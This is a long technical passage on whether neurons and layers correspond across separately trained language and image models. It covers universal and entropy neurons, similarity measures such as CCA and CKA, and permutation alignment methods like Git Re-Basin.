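The neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or word piece, and are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond differently to the same letters depending on whether they form a whole word, start a word or fall in the middle of one, a distinction the token's embedding may not fully capture. The neurons in one subfamily each respond to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

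Another family of neurons depends on the previous token, for example whether it contained a comma, and is most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, concentrated in the first three layers, depend on the token's position in the text regardless of the words. Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms occur at all depths. Many other neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts, non-English text, or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

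Compared with other neurons in their layer, universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, so they are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly. Most other neurons have roughly Gaussian inputs to their activation function. One would expect this difference if universal neurons tend to represent one specific feature each, but the score may exaggerate it because sparse neurons tend to have a lower rotated baseline.

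### What the neurons do to the output

Gurnee and colleagues investigated what a neuron does by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a recognisable effect on these scores. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower them. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the score of every token that begins with a space and lowering the rest.

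In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons become more common after the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely the same pattern. Oddly, suppression neurons are more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain.

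A few neurons were also tested causally. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT2-medium model had some of the largest weights in the model but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Fixing its activation at larger values made the model less certain but barely changed the ranking of the correct token. Fixing 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers had no comparable effect.

The normalisation before the unembedding divides the residual stream by its size, so an output with no direct effect on the logits can still shrink them all by making the stream longer. If the stream's length doubles and there are only two candidate tokens, a lead of 2 logits becomes a lead of 1, and the top token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Gurnee and colleagues call the neuron that does this an entropy neuron, since entropy measures the spread of the predicted probabilities. A neuron one layer earlier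 writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more certain. The paper also reports cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism is probably not this simple on every input.

Their second causal test was on attention heads, which copy information between tokens. A head must distribute a fixed total of attention, and often places all of it on the marker that begins the text. In one GPT2-medium model, the median head's output vector for this marker was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending only to the marker nearly switches the head off. Removing one layer-4 neuron's positive activation from the input of a layer-5 head reduced the head's attention to the marker and made the head's output larger.

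Gurnee and colleagues chose these neurons based on their weights and ran the interventions on single seeds. The tests therefore show what certain neurons do in one model, but not whether a neuron's most correlated partner in another seed has the same effect.

### When the neurons appear during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to earlier stages of training. Versions of the paper differ in the checkpoints and the number of tokens, so the figures here come from the first version. It uses 5 million tokens of text and five GPT2-small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). It compares one model with each of the other four separately and averages the four percentages.

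| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share at the first checkpoint is already 83% of the share at the last one. Most of the increase from zero must therefore have happened in the first quarter of training, which these checkpoints do not cover. The experiment shows slow growth after that point.

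More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was over 90% in the last two layers and lower in layers 3 to 5. If 80% to 100% of the neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint were still universal at 200,000 steps, then 15% to 32% of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps were new. Some neurons may have crossed the threshold for universality, in either direction, while hardly changing.

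Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which raised the loss and changed the predicted probabilities substantially. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons reportedly had a minimal effect. If so, GPT2-small can lose about 94% of its hidden units with little harm, which would be much more surprising than the recurrence of a few neurons. This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. A more informative control would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similarly large weights.

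Removing the universal neurons of the first layer did by far the most damage. This is plausible because many of these neurons identify particular words, and every later layer depends on that information.

### What the percentage measures

The figure of 1% to 5% depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. In the table above, lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubles the share of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share by more than half. To pass, a neuron needs a raw correlation above 0.5, but only slightly above if its baseline is low. At a correlation of 0.5, one neuron's activation linearly explains only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so universal neurons are not necessarily near copies.

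The count also depends on how results from different seeds are combined. Gurnee and colleagues average the excess over four models, so a neuron with an excess of 0.7 in three models and none in the fourth would still pass the 0.5 threshold, with an average of 0.525. Requiring an excess above 0.5 in every model could only reduce the count. Comparing one pair of models at a time, as Nandan and colleagues do, will usually increase it, because more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it, and some of them will pass in one pair but not in another. This may partly explain why Nandan and colleagues report 5.71%, compared with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for the same kind of model, although the checkpoints and texts also differ.

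The method is a form of semi-matching, so several neurons can share a partner. A model can have many duplicate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and all 105 could count as universal if another seed has even one good counterpart. Very few of the apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. A one-to-one matching would give a lower figure if the seeds had different numbers of duplicates.

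The effect of model size on the percentage is less clear. GPT2-medium has twice as many layers as GPT2-small, and wider ones, and a smaller percentage of its neurons are universal. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has the same number and width of layers as GPT2-small, and its percentage is almost the same as GPT2-medium's. Pythia was also trained on different data and without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which the GPT-2 models used. Three models are too few to separate these influences, so there is no basis for extrapolating the percentage to a model with billions of parameters.

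The count also does not distinguish well between unit-level and subspace agreement. If two neurons in one model span the same plane as two in the other but are rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of the dot, their correlations across models are about 0.71. In a layer whose variance is spread over thousands of directions, the rotated baseline could be below 0.1, so all four neurons would count as universal even though none has a single counterpart. Neurons that are equal mixtures of four in the other model would not count as universal, even though the two groups carry the same information.

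Gurnee and colleagues regard their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a network does. The result is good evidence that a catalogue of neurons from one GPT-2 model would mostly fail to describe another, but it only weakly supports the claim that the models represent different things, because a neuron with no match in the other model may still lie in a subspace that both models share.

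### Evidence from gated models

GPT-2 and Pythia have ordinary GELU layers, so we cannot infer from these percentages how many neurons recur in a SwiGLU model such as Llama. Gurnee and colleagues look for the highest positive correlation, which is right for GELU. In SwiGLU, a unit and its counterpart can have opposite signs, so that score could miss about half of all perfect counterparts, and the search should use absolute correlations instead.

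Gated layers may also have fewer duplicates. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that weight decay, which penalises large weights, leads a network to spread a feature over several neurons. Splitting a GELU unit into two halves with the same input vector changes its penalty from $\|w\|^2+\|p\|^2$ to $2\|w\|^2+\tfrac12\|p\|^2$, which is smaller when $\|p\|^2>2\|w\|^2$. For a SwiGLU unit whose value and output vectors have the lengths that minimise the penalty, the same split always increases it, as shown earlier. If this effect matters in practice, a gated model could share as many features across runs as GPT-2 does and still have a lower percentage of universal neurons.

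*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports entropy neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, and also in LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2B, which have gated layers. It confirmed that these neurons write to directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, and that they act through the final normalisation. The LLaMA 2 test replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its average over 4,000 tokens. For some neurons, this changed the entropy of the prediction but rarely changed the most likely token.

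Finding entropy neurons in both GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 is evidence that a role recurs, but not that individual units match. The models differ in architecture and training data. The role is defined by a neuron's effect on confidence, whatever inputs activate it, so two entropy neurons could respond to unrelated texts. The role might also require a different number of units in a gated layer. In GPT-2, one neuron increases the norm of the residual stream and another, writing in the opposite direction, decreases it. A gated unit's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so in principle one unit could do both.

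*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* uses only the weights to classify every MLP neuron in 12 gated models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. A neuron's class depends on whether its output vector is parallel (absolute cosine similarity above 0.5) to either of the vectors it uses to read the residual stream.

| Value vector compared with output vector | Gate vector parallel to output | Gate vector not parallel to output |
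|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not parallel | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction that it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. The conditional versions do so only when the gate also detects something else. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, and about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. These proportions could not arise by chance, because two random vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

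All 12 models follow the same broad pattern. The median cosine between value and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment dominates, and negative at the end. The first layer varies much more from model to model, and only some models have many conditional depletion neurons. (Several models belong to the same family, so they are not 12 independent tests.)

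Such a census uses only angles within each neuron, so it needs no alignment, but it counts types of neurons, not individual neurons. Two models could both have 20% conditional enrichment neurons without sharing any neurons. GPT-2's percentages also may not apply to gated models, because in the census, depletion neurons occur mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2 but mostly in the later layers of gated models.

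The gate and value vectors of most neurons in the census are nearly perpendicular, but in several of the neurons examined closely, both vectors detected the same concept, which the paper calls double checking. This makes the neuron more selective, because its activation is strongly positive only when both readings are positive.

Double checking could also make units harder to match. If the concept corresponds to a direction $u$, a unit can read it with $(u+e)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-e)/\sqrt2$, where $e$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $u$. These two vectors are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with $u$. Two runs could easily learn unrelated vectors $e$. The activation of a bilinear unit is then $\tfrac12\big((u\cdot x)^2-(e\cdot x)^2\big)$. If the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the two runs' units is 0.5, which would fall below Gurnee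 and colleagues' threshold even though both units detect the same concept.

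## Comparing layers as subspaces

A neuron with no single counterpart in another run may still be a weighted sum of several neurons there. Comparing whole layers tests for this. Let $X$ be the table of activations from one run, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column per hidden unit, and let $Y$ be the table for the same layer and inputs in a second run. With its mean subtracted, each column is a vector with $n$ entries, and the columns of each table together span a subspace. Several measures compare these subspaces, and they differ in which transformations of the activations leave them unchanged.

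### Canonical correlation, Procrustes alignment and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the two subspaces, the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. For a smaller layer of $p$ units, the mean squared canonical correlation is

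$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score depends only on the two subspaces, so any invertible linear map of a layer's units leaves it unchanged.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) found that many low-variance directions were mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA, therefore applies CCA only to the directions of largest variance, usually enough of them to explain 99% of the total. The score is the mean of the $\rho_i$. A linear map can change which directions have large variance, so it leaves the score unchanged only if the kept subspace stays the same.

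Orthogonal Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections. It solves

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F .$$

If $Y^\top X=USV^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, the best $Q$ is $UV^\top$. Dividing out the overall size of each table turns the quality of the fit into a score between 0 and 1,

$$r_{\text{rot}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The angle whose cosine is $r_{\text{rot}}$ is the Riemannian shape distance, which *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) relates to the Procrustes distance.

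Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) derived centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* by comparing inputs instead of units. For each network, they computed a table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, $XX^\top$ or $YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. Rotating the units preserves every inner product, so it does not change CKA.

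| Measure | Transformations it ignores |
|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | the same, if the kept subspace does not change |
| Procrustes score, linear CKA | rotation, reflection, one scale factor for the whole layer |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | reordering, a positive scale factor for each unit |

Some similarity measures, such as CCA, ignore every invertible linear map because the next weight matrix can undo one. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives two layers the same score if both have at least as many units as there are inputs and their tables have full rank. With 10,000 tokens, for example, CCA would give a perfect score to almost any two transformer layers of 11,000 hidden units.

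### Why the scores disagree

The earlier example of the dot is the simplest case. The first run has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The second run's units are $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$, which is a 45-degree rotation with a reflection. If the variance is 1, then $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both equal $nI$, whose norm is $\sqrt2\,n$. The matrix $Y^\top X$ is $n$ times an orthogonal matrix, so its squared norm is $2n^2$, and

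$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2n^2}{\sqrt2\,n\cdot\sqrt2\,n}=1 .$$

CCA and the Procrustes score are also 1, even though the best correlation between single units is only 0.71. A score of 1 on any of these three measures therefore does not show that single units match.

They also weight directions differently. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the principal directions of the first layer's activations and their variances, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of the second. Kornblith and colleagues show that

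$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

The mean squared canonical correlation contains the same sum without the variances. Suppose two layers share one direction of variance 100, and each has ten more directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the other layer. CKA is then $100^2/(100^2+10)\approx0.999$, while the mean squared canonical correlation is $1/11$. In the last row of the table, the layers instead share the ten small directions and differ in the large one.

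| Two layers | CKA | Procrustes score | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal units, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share the large direction, differ in ten small ones | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Share ten small directions, differ in the large one | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Kornblith and colleagues defend the emphasis on large directions. They found that these directions were similar across runs, and that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions, were similar too. But in the 64-unit layer before the output of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, two runs shared a subspace of only about 10 dimensions, the number of classes.

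Raghu and colleagues projected a 512-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network onto its first 25 SVCCA directions, and the network's accuracy barely changed. Keeping 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 directions, so they concluded that each direction was spread over five or more neurons on average.

However, that spread is weak evidence against unit-level agreement. If the second network were an exact copy of the first with its units reordered, every direction in the layer would have a canonical correlation of 1. CCA would therefore not favor the unit axes, and would usually return mixtures of many neurons.

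### Finding the same layer in another run

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity measures. They trained ten convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10, from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same position. They left out the final layer of class scores, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

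| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the layer's activity. The regression score is the share of one layer's variance that the other can predict. Versions of CKA that replace the inner product with a Gaussian function of distance scored between 80.6% and 99.3%, depending on the Gaussian's width.

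The advantage of linear CKA did not carry over to transformers. In ten translation models with 12 encoder sublayers each, every measure did much better than chance. When applied to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, mean squared CCA identified the corresponding sublayer in 95.3% of cases and linear CKA in 86.0%. After these outputs were added to the residual stream, the accuracies were 95.2% and 73.6%. The equal layer widths and large sample (75,804 tokens) may have removed CCA's main disadvantages in this test.

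The test assumes that the layer at the same position is the most similar one, which is plausible but unproven. It also checks only the ranking of layers, so a measure can pass even if all its values are low. And it doesn't show whether single units match, since linear CKA would still find 99.3% of the counterpart layers if every layer of one network were randomly rotated.

### Criticisms of CKA

CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random tables as the ratio of units to inputs grows. For two unrelated layers, each with $N$ uncorrelated units of equal variance, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about $N/(n+N+1)$ on $n$ inputs. With 4,096 units, this is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs,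 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. The inflation is smaller if a few directions carry most of the variance.

A good remedy is to replace the sums in the numerator and denominator with unbiased estimates. The corrected score can be negative, and a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

Davari and colleagues, whose work the 2024 paper also summarises, make a second criticism. They found that moving the activations of a subset of inputs can change CKA greatly, and that someone can deliberately manipulate the score without changing what the network does. This is possible because CKA weights directions by their variance. For example, two identical layers with ten directions of variance 1 have a CKA of 1. Shifting a random tenth of the inputs in one layer by 33 units along an eleventh direction,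 which the next layer ignores, gives that direction a variance of about 98 and lowers CKA to 0.03. Debiasing would not help, because the drop comes from the weighting and would persist with unlimited data.

Noise can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on the CKA between two representations that are identical except that one has strong, irrelevant noise in many directions. For a $k$-dimensional signal and $P$ inputs, the bound is of order $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is about 0.03 for $k=10$ and $P=10{,}000$.

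A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two layers differ. Yamins and Nayebi prove more generally that CKA can be low even when two layers have an exact affine relation, because duplicating or rescaling units changes the weight CKA gives each direction. They define a canonical form of CKA that removes the effect of duplication and rescaling, so exact agreement gives a perfect score.

The choice of similarity measure matters particularly for gated layers, because the scale of each unit's activation in them is arbitrary. Suppose two runs have the same 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, except that one unit's activation is ten times as large in the second run. The layers can compute the same function, and CCA is still 1, but the Procrustes score is 0.77 and CKA is 0.20.

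No rotation-invariant score can ignore such differences without losing its other advantages because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, a measure that ignores both rotations and the scales of individual features must ignore every invertible linear map. The practical solution is to scale each unit to variance 1 before computing CKA, but this makes the result depend on the axes. For example, if two uncorrelated units have variances 9 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives a pair whose CKA with the original is 1 without scaling and 0.78 with it. Reporting both values is safer.

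High values are more informative, and they do not seem to reflect only the grouping of inputs into classes. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 class and got results similar to those for all images together. Yamins and Nayebi show that high linear CKA implies high similarity under Procrustes alignment with rescaling. That guarantee must weaken as the number of directions grows, since an example later in this section has a CKA of 0.999 and a Procrustes score of only 0.5.

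### Groups of units that span the same subspace

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* uses a stricter comparison that keeps track of the units. A group of units in one run matches a group in the other if each unit in either group is close to a weighted sum of the units in the other group. "Close" means the error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the length of the unit's activation vector. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the weighted sum must account for at least 75% of the squared length.

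In an example from the paper, the first run has units with activation vectors $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, and the second has $y_1=(1,0)$ and $y_2=(1,1)$. The unit $x_1$ matches $y_1$, and the set $\{x_1,x_2\}$ matches $\{y_1,y_2\}$ because both sets span the plane. But $x_2$ and $y_2$ do not match on their own.

The union of any two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest match, called the maximum match. To find it, the algorithm starts with all units in both runs. It repeatedly removes every unit that the remaining units of the other run cannot reproduce within the tolerance, until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

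A simple match is a match that is not a union of smaller matches. The runs agree at the unit level if most simple matches contain one unit from each run, but only as subspaces if they contain large groups. To find a smallest match around a given unit, the algorithm starts from the maximum match, deletes another unit and recomputes the match. If the result still contains the given unit, the algorithm keeps the deletion; otherwise it restores the deleted unit. With a tolerance above zero, the number of simple matches can grow exponentially, so the experiments only estimate the distribution of their sizes.

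The experiments used VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with five different starting points for each setting. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and close to zero in deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, and the paper attributes this to their small filters, which can produce only a low-dimensional set of activations. Some layers near the output also scored higher, presumably because accurate networks must give similar answers. Even these layers had few small simple matches, and the paper concludes that almost no single neurons or small groups learn similar representations.

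A layer can have high CKA even when its maximum match is empty. Suppose the layer has 4,096 units in each run, and each unit is the sum of a signal common to all units in both runs and its own independent noise, with equal variances. The common signal adds up across units, so it gives the layer one direction with thousands of times the variance of any other, and CKA is 0.999. But a unit's noise can't be predicted from the other run, so the best weighted sum of that run's units explains only about half of the unit's variance. The remaining error is 0.71 of the unit's length, which exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon=0.5$ for every unit, so the maximum match is empty.

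The repeated deletions make the match score even stricter. Each unit that fails can no longer help reproduce units in the other run, so a few failures can cause more. The tolerance also explains much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results, which counted partners with a correlation above 0.5. For centred activations, a one-to-one match at $\varepsilon=0.5$ requires a correlation of at least 0.87.

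The paper leaves open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong measure. Its results are good evidence that most of these units cannot be reconstructed accurately from another run, but weak evidence that the networks share no important directions.

### Permutation against rotation

To find out whether single units match, an investigator can align the same two layers twice, once with the best permutation and once with the best rotation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) defines both alignments alongside a third, the best unrestricted linear map. If every unit has variance 1, the permutation score is the average correlation after one-to-one matching:

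$$r_{\text{perm}}=\max_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N C_{i,\pi(i)} .$$

Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so $r_{\text{perm}}$ can never exceed $r_{\text{rot}}$. For gated layers, the correlations should again be absolute ones.

When the layers have different widths, soft matching takes the place of the permutation. *Soft Matching Distance* defines the distance between layers with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units as

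$$d=\sqrt{\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the units' activation vectors. The entries of $T$ are non-negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column sums to $1/N_y$. One can think of $T$ as a plan for moving goods from $N_x$ warehouses to $N_y$ others as cheaply as possible, where a warehouse may split its stock. The resulting distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

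If a permutation aligns the layers nearly as well as a rotation, the runs agree at the unit level. If the rotation does much better, the runs share a subspace but not its axes. The rule uses the gap between the two fits rather than the correlations alone, because noise in each unit can leave even true counterparts only modestly correlated.

Three idealised pairs of layers with 4,096 units show how the scores behave. The values are original calculations and assume unlimited data. In the first pair, half of each unit's variance comes from a signal it shares only with its counterpart, and the rest is noise unique to that unit. In the second, one layer is a random rotation of the other. In the third, which is the earlier example, all units share one signal. The linear score is the correlation between a unit and its best linear prediction from the other run.

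| Pair of layers | Random pairing | Best permutation | Best rotation | Best linear map | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counterparts | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random rotation | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One common signal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.999 |

In the table, CKA is lowest for the only pair whose units have individual counterparts. The decision rule fails in the case with one common signal, where the best permutation does as well as the rotation even though no unit has a particular partner. A random pairing also scores just as high as the best one in this case. Showing unit-level agreement therefore requires both a small gap between the best permutation and the rotation, and a large gap between the best permutation and a random one.

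Intermediate results can be ambiguous. A permutation score of about 0.5 with a rotation score of 1 could mean that half the units have exact counterparts and the other half are rotated, or that every unit is an equal mixture of four units in the other run. A histogram of the matched correlations would distinguish these cases, since the first would have groups near 1 and zero, while the second would have all its values near 0.5.

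Finite samples make the gap look larger than it is, because a rotation has far more freedom than a permutation to fit noise. With 100,000 inputs and two unrelated layers of 4,096 uncorrelated units each, the best permutation scores about 0.01, the best rotation about 0.17 and the best linear map about 0.20. Researchers should therefore fit the alignment on some of the inputs and compute the scores on others.

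*Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends this precaution and gives an example of how misleading unaligned coordinates can be. It compares the last features before the output layer in three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 from different seeds. The average correlation between feature $j$ in one run and feature $j$ in another was 0.003, while linear CKA was 0.852. The paper reports that the features were reliable after Procrustes alignment and attributes the low correlation to the arbitrary choice of basis. But we would also expect a correlation near zero if every feature had an exact counterpart at a different index. The two figures show that the runs have a lot in common, but testing whether they share individual units would require finding the permutation that best matches them.

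The rotation tests of Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, described earlier, use random rotations, so they do not measure the gap in the decision rule, which depends on the best rotation.

Some theory predicts which of these alignments to expect. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves that if training always leads to the same outputs, the representations inside a network are approximately the same across runs, up to a rotation, reflection and shift. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances locally by a factor of at most $1+L$, the bound on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The square root is 0.14 for $L=0.01$ and 0.46 for $L=0.1$, so the guarantee is strong only for networks that nearly preserve distances. For the last layer before the output of a classifier or language model, earlier theory guarantees agreement only up to an invertible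 linear map.

The paper then removes the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding axes along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. In theory, this leaves only the order and signs of the axes undetermined, and the paper reports that it also works on pretrained models. However, the axes that ICA finds need not be the hidden units. If two runs shared well-defined directions that were each spread over many units, the permutation score would be low for the units and high for the ICA components. ICA also cannot choose axes within a group of directions whose activations are jointly Gaussian, because every rotation of them is equally independent once their variances are equal.

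In a gated layer, the down-projection $P$ is linear in the hidden activations, so it could produce the same output from any invertible mixture of them. Two runs can therefore compute the same layer output if their activations span the same subspace. But, as shown earlier, the gate and value branches usually cannot produce a rotated set of activations exactly. If a rotation aligned two such layers much better than a permutation did, the two runs would have learned different products with nearly the same span. For bilinear layers, an investigator can also compare the eigenvectors of the interaction matrices.

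## Permuting one network onto another before averaging weights

Another way to test for correspondence is to reorder the hidden units of one network to line up with those of the other, average the two sets of weights, and check whether the averaged network still works. If each unit's partner is a near copy of it, averaging changes little. The reverse inference, that the units match because the averaged network works, is much weaker than it looks.

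### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the complete weights of two trained networks, and $L$ the loss. The straight line between them consists of the networks with weights $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{\lambda}\,L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big),$$

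and the two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Some authors subtract $(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)+\lambda L(\theta_B)$ instead. If the endpoints have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss rises evenly between them, the first definition gives a barrier of 0.1 and the second gives none. With equal endpoints the definitions agree.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain connected networks. One is to train a single network for a while and then continue training two copies separately, so the copies share their early training and are not independent runs. The other is to train two networks independently and then permute the units of one of them.

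Without a permutation, there are usually high barriers between independently trained networks. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) measured these barriers for image classifiers in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For VGG16 and ResNet18, it was about 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% with a hundred, so the averaged deep networks apparently did no better than chance.

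Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these barriers result from the order of the units. They proposed that, if the networks are wide enough, the units of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be reordered so that no barriers remain between those solutions. The conjecture covers only sufficiently wide networks, so a barrier between two narrow networks does not refute it.

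Their own evidence was indirect. They proved a version for networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ inputs, but only for random weights before training. The error in the theorem shrinks as $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so with ten inputs, halving it requires about 17 million times as many units. They also compared the barriers between separate runs with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single run, and found them very similar across more than 3,000 trained networks. But Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) pointed out in *Git Re-Basin* that this similarity would also appear if separate runs had barriers that no permutation could remove. A direct search by simulated annealing, a randomised trial-and-error method, removed the barrier for some small MNIST networks but failed on VGG and ResNet.

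### How Git Re-Basin finds a permutation

A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ possible orders, too many to compute the averaged network's loss for each one. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three less computationally intensive criteria for choosing an order.

Activation matching applies the one-to-one matching described earlier to each layer separately. It scores each pair of units by the inner product of their activations, though correlations reportedly worked equally well.

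Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutations that bring the weights of network B as close as possible to those of A, or equivalently that maximise the inner product of the two weight vectors. For a network with two hidden layers and permutation matrices $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\langle W_1^A,\ \Pi_1W_1^B\rangle+\langle W_2^A,\ \Pi_2W_2^B\Pi_1^\top\rangle+\langle W_3^A,\ W_3^B\Pi_2^\top\rangle,$$

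where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations because reordering the first hidden layer also reorders the columns of the next weight matrix. The best order for one layer therefore depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

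Their algorithm gets around this by changing one layer at a time:

1. Start with every layer of B in its original order.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and hold the order of all other layers fixed. Compute the score matrix

$$W_\ell^A\,\Pi_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top\,\Pi_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B .$$

3. Solve the linear assignment problem for this matrix and use the result as the layer's new order.
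4. Visit the other layers in random order in the same way, and repeat until nothing changes.

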